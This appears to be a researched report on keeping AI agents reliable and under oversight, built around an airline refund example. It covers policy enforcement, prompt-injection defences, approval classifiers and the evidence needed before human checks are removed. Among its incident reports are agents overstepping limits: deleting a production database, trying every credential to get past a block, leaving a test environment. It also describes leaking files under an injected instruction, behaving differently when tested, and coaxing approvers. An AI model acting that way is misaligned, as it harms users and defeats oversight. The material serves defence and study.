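Suppose a passenger with an insured economy ticket writes that their daughter has a fever and asks for a refund. The airline's AI agent proposes refunding $900. The table lists eight checks that this refund goes through and the dimension of reliability that each mainly protects. Pan and colleagues added two of these dimensions, recoverability and governability.

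| Check | What must hold for the $900 refund | Protects |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The request has a real tool name, a reservation number and an amount in digits | Robustness |
| Permission | The agent may issue refunds, and the reservation belongs to this customer | Safety |
| Fixed rules | The record shows insurance and a covered reason, the customer paid at least $900, and there is no earlier refund | Safety, consistency |
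| Model's judgment | The customer wanted a refund and not a later flight | Safety |
| Human confirmation | A member of staff approves, because the amount is over $500 | Safety |
| Reversible execution | The payment stays pending for an hour, and staff can cancel it | Recoverability |
| Database check | The database shows one refund of $900 to the right card | Predictability |
| Log entry | The log links the request, each verdict and the result | Governability |

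The format check protects robustness because, if a supplier renames a field, the agent gets an error message instead of sending a wrong payment. Fixed rules protect consistency as well as safety, since two customers with the same facts get the same decision. Reading the database afterwards protects predictability, because the agent then reports success only if the refund exists. The fastest checks come first. Ordinary code applies the rules in milliseconds, so the checking model and the staff only have to examine requests that pass.

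### Why the rules sit outside the model

An instruction in a prompt makes the right action more likely but can't guarantee it. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to. If the agent's permissions had let it read the database but not delete anything, the database would have rejected any delete command from the agent.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when an agent summarised a document containing a planted instruction to email secret files to an outsider. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, which checks each action against fixed rules, it sent them in none, and it still completed all five harmless versions of the task. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, so current models may resist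 this attack better.

Agents also break policies when nobody is attacking them. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), an agent based on a small open model had the airline policy in its prompt. Of its 353 calls that changed the database, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% under a looser reading of the rule on customer confirmation. With fixed rules outside the model, the agent made 116 such calls, and 2.6% broke the policy. The agent was also more consistent, with the ratio of pass^5 to accuracy rising from 0.51 to 0.67.

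The gains were less even among stronger models. On the airline tasks, FORGE raised the average pass^4 of three leading models from 58% to 67%, while adding less than 7% to the running time and less than 4% to the cost. GPT-5.2 improved from 34% to 62%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 68%. FORGE blocked nothing in most combinations of task and model, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

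Coding agents seldom need to be stopped, but some keep trying when they are blocked. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), enforced rules blocked requests in only 5 of 90 steps. In one run, the software blocked a destructive command seven times, even though the agent tried every credential it could find.

OpenAI agents left a test environment in July 2026, so the limits around an agent need testing too. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's authority like that of an untrusted service account, a login for software that gives it only the access its job requires.

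### What fixed rules can express

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The airline's limit on refunds might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger refund
check amount_over_500
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before each refund, the software runs a short function, `amount_over_500`. If it returns true, the agent has to wait until a person approves or stops the refund. Other rules can end the run, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

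With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs. In tests of household robots, it prevented every hazardous action, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the robots' success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took about one to three milliseconds.

A rule may also depend on what happened earlier. The airline might require that the agent has looked up the reservation and that the customer has agreed to the exact refund before the agent issues it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote rules of this kind in Lean and proved that their software applies them as defined. If information is missing, the software blocks the action.

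Five Qwen models were tested on customer-service tasks with and without rules for refusing forbidden calls. The agents carried out at least 33 such calls without the rules and none with them. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a refusal gave no reason, but only to 70.9% when it named the broken rule and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm.

A model acting as judge still flagged a policy violation in 6.5% of runs with rules and hints, compared with 9.7% of runs without rules. Some of those flags may be mistakes, but the judge also checked parts of the policy that the rules didn't cover.

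Many of those parts concern the conversation. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) estimate that about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements are procedural, such as offering insurance and getting an answer. A rule that receives only the reservation number and the amount can't check whether those steps took place. Software that searches the customer's messages for words such as "sick" or "fever" would miss a customer who writes that "my little girl is burning up".

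Kang and colleagues therefore have a second model read the whole conversation before each change to the database. The table compares the agents' pass^4 on 50 airline tasks with no check, with fixed rules that use only the tool's arguments, and with the second model.

| Agent | No check | Fixed rules | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
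| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The fixed rules made two of the agents worse because they blocked legitimate changes. The second model needed the conversation. When the researchers removed it from a simpler version of the check, GPT-5.4 failed all 104 runs that required a change. The gains for individual agents are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but the pooled results support an overall improvement.

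Checking an action with a model takes longer than applying a fixed rule. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt this check, it lengthened runs by 74%. Like any model used as a verifier, it also sometimes approves actions it should reject, so an airline should keep fixed rules for every limit that such rules can express, such as the maximum refund.

### Rules that a model writes

Turning a long policy into rules by hand takes time, so several systems have a model do it. These rules need checking before anyone enforces them. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

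The shop's policy told the agent to verify a customer's identity first, and this instruction became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. The blocked tools included the two that verify identity, so no conversation could have got past the first step. One airline rule required the customer's approval before the agent could even look up a flight's status. Simple software found such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs.

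A rule can also be enforced exactly as written and still misstate the policy it came from. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake when they replayed old conversations that had ended well and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. An airline could also replay a month of past refunds before enforcing a new rule.

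### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants an instruction in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read. Developers designed many permission systems mainly to stop it, and tests of these systems provide some of the best measurements of the drawbacks of limiting an agent's actions.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model list the tool calls that a task needs before the agent reads any outside text. The list changes as the agent learns more:

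1. The model proposes a new list, for example one that allows refunds only to the card on the reservation.
2. An automatic logic solver works out whether the new list permits anything the old one did not.
3. If it permits nothing new, the software applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Only 6% of the changes to the list of permitted actions needed approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every expansion of the list automatically. When a person reviewed the initial list and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as persuading an agent to prefer one seller's product.

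CaMeL, another 2025 system, separates planning from reading. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one model that writes a plan from the user's request alone and a second that reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. A program then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before every tool call. An email can therefore supply a date for the plan but can't add a step to it. CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. According to Yu and colleagues, it also lowers task success by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

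The next table gives results for Progent and three 2026 systems, each compared with the same agent without that system. Yu and colleagues ran both banking tests.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, banking | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| FORGE, all AgentDojo tasks | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
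| LEANGUARD, agents that may only read | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, and the banking test has only 16 harmless tasks. But every system blocked useful work along with the attacks. LEANGUARD's large loss comes from a setting that barred agents from changing anything, although many tasks required changes.

The hardest cases are tasks in which the agent has to act on information it finds during the task. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, for example, the account number may appear only in the bill. A rule that allows payments only to known accounts stops a fraudulent bill, but it also stops a genuine one from a new supplier. Airline refunds avoid this problem because the card is already on the reservation, but an assistant that pays arbitrary bills has no such record.

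### When a person has to approve

Many coding agents pause for the user's approval before they run a command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

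An experiment in the August article is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk.

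People also avoid the prompts. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

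Fewer, more informative prompts should help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, although some of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The prompt for the $900 refund could show staff the customer's reason, the insurance terms, the card and the deadline for cancelling the payment.

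The approval should also cover only what the person saw. LEANGUARD ties each single-use confirmation to one exact action and one state of the records. If the agent changes the amount to $950, it has to ask again.

A user's refusal can be ambiguous too. If the user rejects one way of issuing a refund, for example, the agent will usually look for another. This is helpful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the refund itself.

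### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval. Other actions go through a fast filter that tends to block, and anything it flags goes through a slower check that includes written reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decisions. It doesn't receive the tools' results either, so instructions planted in them don't reach it.

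Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At 0.4%, the software would needlessly block an agent about once every 250 actions. The agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands control back to the user. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

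In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might write "Clean up the PR", and the classifier might let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. An airline's classifier could make the same mistake by letting an agent cancel a trip when the customer had only written "please sort this out".

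In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users that month. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands that did reach it, so the two results are compatible. A company therefore needs to know which actions bypass the classifier as well as how often it is wrong.

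Whether a classifier improves safety also depends on the user. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and even an imperfect classifier is an improvement for those users. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be less safe for someone who already reads every command carefully.

### Undoing, confirming and recording

Reversible execution limits the damage when a wrong action passes every earlier check. Version control lets a programmer restore a file that an agent has damaged. A payment is harder to reverse, so the airline's software first marks the $900 as pending for an hour. It should also hold the passenger's seat during that hour so that staff can restore the booking.

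Suppose the payment service then fails to reply. The refund may have gone through, so an agent that tries again could pay the customer $1,800. LEANGUARD prevents this by recording each call before the tool runs and blocking any repeat of a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. The airline's software can then check the payment records and retry only if they show that the first attempt failed.

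The software should also check the records after a call that seems to have worked, because a reply of "success" may mean only that the service accepted the request. It should confirm the amount, the card and the state of the reservation before the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The log has to connect each request to its own result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), which audited old runs of customer-service agents, found that most of the logs used the same identifier for more than one call. An earlier labelling program had therefore matched some completed actions with unrelated results. In an airline's log, this could make a failed refund look like a paid one. The log needs to give each call a unique identifier and record the version of the rules in force and the name of anyone who approved the call.

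### When one agent hands work to another

Larger systems often divide a job among several agents. The airline's main agent might talk to the customer and pass refunds to a payments agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that each handoff can lose information. The payments agent may receive only a reservation number, an amount, and a credential that identifies the software but not the customer. The bank's system accepts the credential, although nothing in the request connects the payment to what the customer asked for.

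It is hard to pass authority to agents correctly. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers two simple approaches. If every agent inherits the user's full authority, an agent that only needs to read a reservation can also cancel it. If each agent has only its own fixed permissions, it may be unable to finish the job. An agent with broad permissions can also be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The airline could instead pass on a narrower permission with each task, such as permission to issue one refund of up to $900 on one reservation within the next hour.

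*MasDrift* (2026) describes a way to preserve the user's original intention. Before the agents start, a model turns the request into a rule for every available tool, specifying the permitted scope and whether the action needs approval first. If a rule is missing or malformed, the tool requires the user's confirmation.

Classifiers also need the user's original request. When the main agent in Claude Code starts a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested would look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's own words. It runs the classifier again when the results come back, because something the second agent read may have misled it.

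Enforcing one agent's authority over others need not reduce accuracy. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on five agents that looked for links between drugs and health problems. The agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before using a government database. Without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. FORGE blocked all such requests, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. They reached the right answer in every run with or without FORGE, but FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

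Longer chains of delegation may need stricter enforcement. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which violations of authority increased with the number of handoffs. In some cases the agents also completed more of their tasks, so a company that tracked only completed tasks would see an improvement and miss the violations.

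## How much evidence should come before a human check is removed?

In the refund example, an employee approves every refund over $500. The airline may want to drop that approval once its AI agent has a good enough record. Whether a record is good enough depends on how much a mistake costs and how closely past requests resemble future ones.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Its five levels differ in the user's role. The table applies them to the airline, with its staff as the users.

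| Level | User's role | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Staff handle the request and ask the agent for help, such as looking up a fare rule |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and the agent share the work, and staff can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks staff for advice, such as whether the insurance covers a child's fever |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs approval, such as for a refund over $500 |
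| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and staff can only read its logs or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator can work at level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of a company's own agents, adopts the same levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

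An airline can set different levels for different actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether people can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approves it. The airline could let the agent change seats at level 5, since staff can change them back, and keep refunds at level 4.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find out how much help an agent needs. Testers set a target success rate and run the agent alone. If it misses the target, they add approvals, then advice, then more active help until it reaches the target. Suppose the target is 99%, and the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks alone, 96% with approvals and 99% with advice. It then belongs at level 3, because it needs advice to reach the target.

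### How users extend autonomy in practice

Users of coding agents tend to require fewer approvals as they get used to the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.) Anthropic thinks experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. Some may just have taken a while to change the default settings, which required approval for every action.

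The longest turns also grew longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust contributed as well as growing ability. All these figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for many users.

In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't detect reviews that took place elsewhere in a customer's software.

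A user can become familiar with an agent without measuring its failure rate. Even after 750 sessions without a serious failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one session in 250.

### What a clean record proves

That figure comes from a simple calculation. If an agent fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

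(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A record of 300 runs without a failure supports a failure rate of at most 1%, and 3,000 such runs support a rate of at most 0.1%. If any runs fail, more runs are needed to support the same limit.

| Failures found | Runs needed to support 1% | Runs needed to support 0.1% |
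|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 780 | 7,800 |

Under the earlier deferral rule, acting without review is cheaper when the chance of an error is below r/e, where r is the cost of a review and e is the cost of an error, so an airline should require an error rate below r/e. Setting 3/n equal to r/e gives n = 3e/r, the number of clean runs needed. If a review costs $5, the airline needs 300 clean runs before it stops reviewing actions whose errors cost $500, and 30,000 if they cost $50,000. At a thousand requests a day, 300 runs take less than a day to collect and 30,000 take a month.

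Both numbers hold only if reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers miss 20% of wrong results, 300 runs without a detected failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.25%. If they miss half, that limit rises to 2%.

### From sandbox to unattended work

An airline can remove its human checks in stages and decide beforehand what evidence each stage requires. The table shows one possible path for ordinary refunds, where a mistake costs about $500.

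| Stage | What staff do | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Test the agent on simulated customers and a copy of the database | 300 clean runs on varied tasks, and no severe failure in stress tests | |
| Shadow running | Handle real requests while software records what the agent would have done | 300 clean proposals on real requests | A kind of failure that the sandbox tests missed |
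| Approval of every action | Approve or reject each refund before it takes effect | 300 clean proposals for each common kind of request, and proof that reviewers catch planted errors | A severe wrong proposal |
| Sampled audits | Check a random 5% of refunds afterwards | 3,000 clean audits, and a tested way to reverse refunds | A severe failure, or too many ordinary ones |
| Unattended work | Investigate alerts and complaints | | Rising complaints or reversals, or a change in the requests |

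Shadow running uses real requests, but the agent never talks to the customer, so it doesn't show how a customer would have reacted to the agent's questions. Having reviewers approve every action covers the whole conversation, but they see the agent's proposal before they decide, which makes them more likely to accept a wrong one. The planted errors measure how often this happens, and the software has to block any that a reviewer approves.

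Sampled audits take far less work than full review and can measure the failure rate if software picks the cases at random. For example, staff might audit 50 of 1,000 refunds a day. If a fault raises the failure rate to 5%, they have a 92% chance of finding a failure the same day. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, they take four days on average to find one, and by then about 20 wrong refunds have gone out.

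Even an acceptable agent sometimes fails, so one ordinary failure isn't a good reason to restore the human check. With a true failure rate of 1%, staff would find ten or more failures in 500 audits only about 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable trigger for restoring it. Recalculating every day makes false alarms more likely, so staff who do this need a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks at the data. Pan and colleagues recommend choosing such tests according to the consequences of false alarms and late detection. They also recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, from extra logging through human confirmation to disconnecting the agent from other systems.

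The last move has a stricter standard because staff no longer measure the failure rate directly once it is made. Some actions may never reach that stage. Pan and colleagues advise companies to start with tasks that a person confirms, and to keep a check on irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use. They also want a company to write down its reliability claim, and what would make the evidence out of date, before it gives an agent more autonomy.

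### Very rare failures

A company can collect 3,000 clean runs fairly easily, but the method becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what to expect from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is:

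t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. The same calculation works for requests. An airline agent that has handled 3,000 requests without a failure has a 75% chance of handling the next day's 1,000 without one, and a 9% chance of handling the next 30,000 without one. A program would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another billion.

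Even with many copies running at once, testing can take too long to show that a system is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for one failure, and one failure is far too few to estimate the rate well.

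Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults appear first, so each improvement takes more testing than the one before.

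AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run thousands of simulated customer requests at once. Butler and Finelli found that a system that receives one input a day could reach the same target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The number of runs is therefore seldom the main obstacle, but someone still has to determine whether each result was right, and simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

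Self-driving cars have to be tested largely in real traffic. US drivers have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years with the same fleet, and the test would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

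*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the same exact formula as the 3/n rule. It has limited force against the 5 billion miles, because about 43 deaths would occur over that distance and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation usable above 30 deaths.

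### When clean runs count for less

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each and each task always gives the same result, they have only 30 independent results, so a record with no failures gives an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate instead of 1%. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier to count independent judges gives about 55 independent runs and a bound of 5.5%.

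The test requests also have to resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one setting can't be used to predict its reliability in another, and that the same operating system performs very differently from site to site. Even a representative test contains few examples of unusual requests. If partly flown trips make up a tenth of 3,000 clean runs, the record supports a failure rate below 0.1% overall but only below 1% for those trips. A situation that occurs once in a thousand requests would appear about three times in the test, and the agent could fail on more than half of such requests in general yet pass all three.

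Severe failures are even harder to rule out. An agent that exposes a customer's data once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a single exposure. If it then handled 1,000 requests a day, it would expose a customer's data about once every ten days.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Its clean sandbox runs would then be poor evidence about its behaviour with customers, and more of them wouldn't help. Shadow running on real requests gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, as do later audits by staff. Feng and colleagues raise the related concern that, at level 4, an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

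### When the evidence expires

A clean record applies only to the version of the whole system that produced it, so when the airline switches to a new model, the old runs no longer directly measure the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time.

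When an agent must meet a very strict reliability requirement, its operator may replace the model before collecting enough evidence about it. Showing a failure rate of 0.001% takes 300,000 runs without a failure, or 300 days at a thousand requests a day. An airline that changes its model every three months would never collect that many runs for any one version, and would have to rely on limits outside the model.

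Feng and colleagues apply this principle to certificates. They propose that an independent body test an agent privately, then certify the highest level at which it may operate. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, although renewal could be quick after a minor change. Pan and colleagues extend the principle to systems that modify themselves. They would treat each lasting change as a repair, with a new version number, independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. A person would have to confirm any important change.

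A sensible airline would return the agent to shadow running or full approval when the agent gets a new model, but repeat only the affected tests after a small change. It should also fix the model version in its contract where it can, so that the supplier doesn't replace the model without notice.

### Getting more from fewer runs

Tests are more efficient when they concentrate on the cases most likely to fail. Suppose the agent fails only on partly flown trips, which make up a tenth of requests. Then 300 clean runs on those trips support a failure rate of at most 1% for them and 0.1% overall. Supporting the same overall rate with randomly chosen requests would take 3,000 clean runs. The smaller test is enough only if the agent doesn't fail on other requests.

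Pan and colleagues describe three ways to concentrate tests: increasing the number of tasks, adding errors or hostile text to the inputs, and making tools fail. Engineers similarly test a beam under more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the reasoning behind such tests doesn't transfer well to software, which tends to fail on unusual combinations of events rather than under too much measurable stress. An agent that handles hostile messages well may still misread an ordinary date. Stress tests are therefore better at finding faults than at estimating how often they occur.

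Earlier evidence also helps, though less than people often expect. Suppose the airline's earlier evidence for trusting the agent is as convincing as 3,000 clean requests. After 3,000 more clean requests, the chance of a clean next day is 6,000/7,000, or 86%, compared with 75% without the earlier evidence. A good record with similar products helps even less. If a company's last five agents all met its standard, and it knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 6/7 chance of meeting it.

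Fixed limits outside the model can reduce the evidence needed, because they make some failures impossible. If an agent's refund tool can't pay out more than the customer paid, testers only need to check the tool, rather than run the agent thousands of times to show that it never refunds more than that.

Monitoring in real use provides evidence that tests cannot. Pan and colleagues suggest watching for changes in the requests and in how often the agent hands cases over, staff overrule it, and its tools fail. These changes can reveal a problem before customers complain.

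### Failures per mile

Monitoring can mislead if a company counts failures without recording how much work the system did. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate |
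|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but seven times Waymo's rate.

Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the fall from no change, and they concluded that monitoring should continue. Only Cruise and Pony AI showed a clear improvement.

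A disengagement is also an imperfect measure of danger, because it isn't a crash and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. The companies may also have driven on different kinds of roads. Corrections by an airline's staff are an imperfect measure too, because they depend on how closely the staff look as well as on how often the agent is wrong.

For an agent, requests, tool calls or hours of work might take the place of miles. If staff correct 20 of 1,000 refunds in one month and 60 of 6,000 in the next, the correction rate has halved even though the number of corrections has tripled. When staff audit only a sample, they have to divide the number of corrections by the number of refunds they audited. Pan and colleagues note that no public collection of agent failures yet records how much the agents were used. An airline can use such collections to learn what might go wrong,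 but it has to measure the rates itself.

### Current rules and guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers have to state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so an airline's refund agent would probably fall outside the rule. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

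In the United States, guidance from NIST is voluntary. Its draft TEVV-Athlon framework has four steps, which Pan and colleagues summarise as setting objectives, building tests for the specific context, taking measurements and questioning the evidence. NIST's older risk management framework covers both testing and monitoring after deployment. Neither document specifies how many error-free runs a company needs before removing a human check.

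Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the sandbox, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. They also want the requirements to rise with autonomy. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* adds incident reporting and regular retesting, which would reveal a slow decline. Each company would choose its own minimum scores, which is reasonable because the harm from a mistake varies so much.

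### The case against strict thresholds

A strict threshold can keep a good system out of use. Kalra and Paddock call this a serious error, because people keep dying in crashes that safer cars would have avoided. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients if human surgeons often fail at the same operation. If an airline's staff get 3% of refunds wrong, and an agent gets 1% wrong with mistakes that are no more severe, requiring an error rate of 0.1% would keep the worse process in place.

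Small tests that allow no failures add to the delay because they can reject reliable agents, and lengthening the test is a better remedy than lowering the standard. Suppose the airline requires 300 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of that limit, fails the test 26% of the time. If the airline instead uses 630 runs and allows two failures, the same agent passes 97% of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 1% still has only a 5% chance of passing.

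Thresholds also give developers a reason to improve the score without improving the agent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence, and that companies might use a good score to justify deploying an agent too early. They regard a minimum score as necessary but not sufficient, since an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

A developer who tests many versions of an agent may get one past the threshold by chance. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The airline should therefore choose its final version first, test it once on requests the developers have never seen, and keep a record of every earlier attempt.
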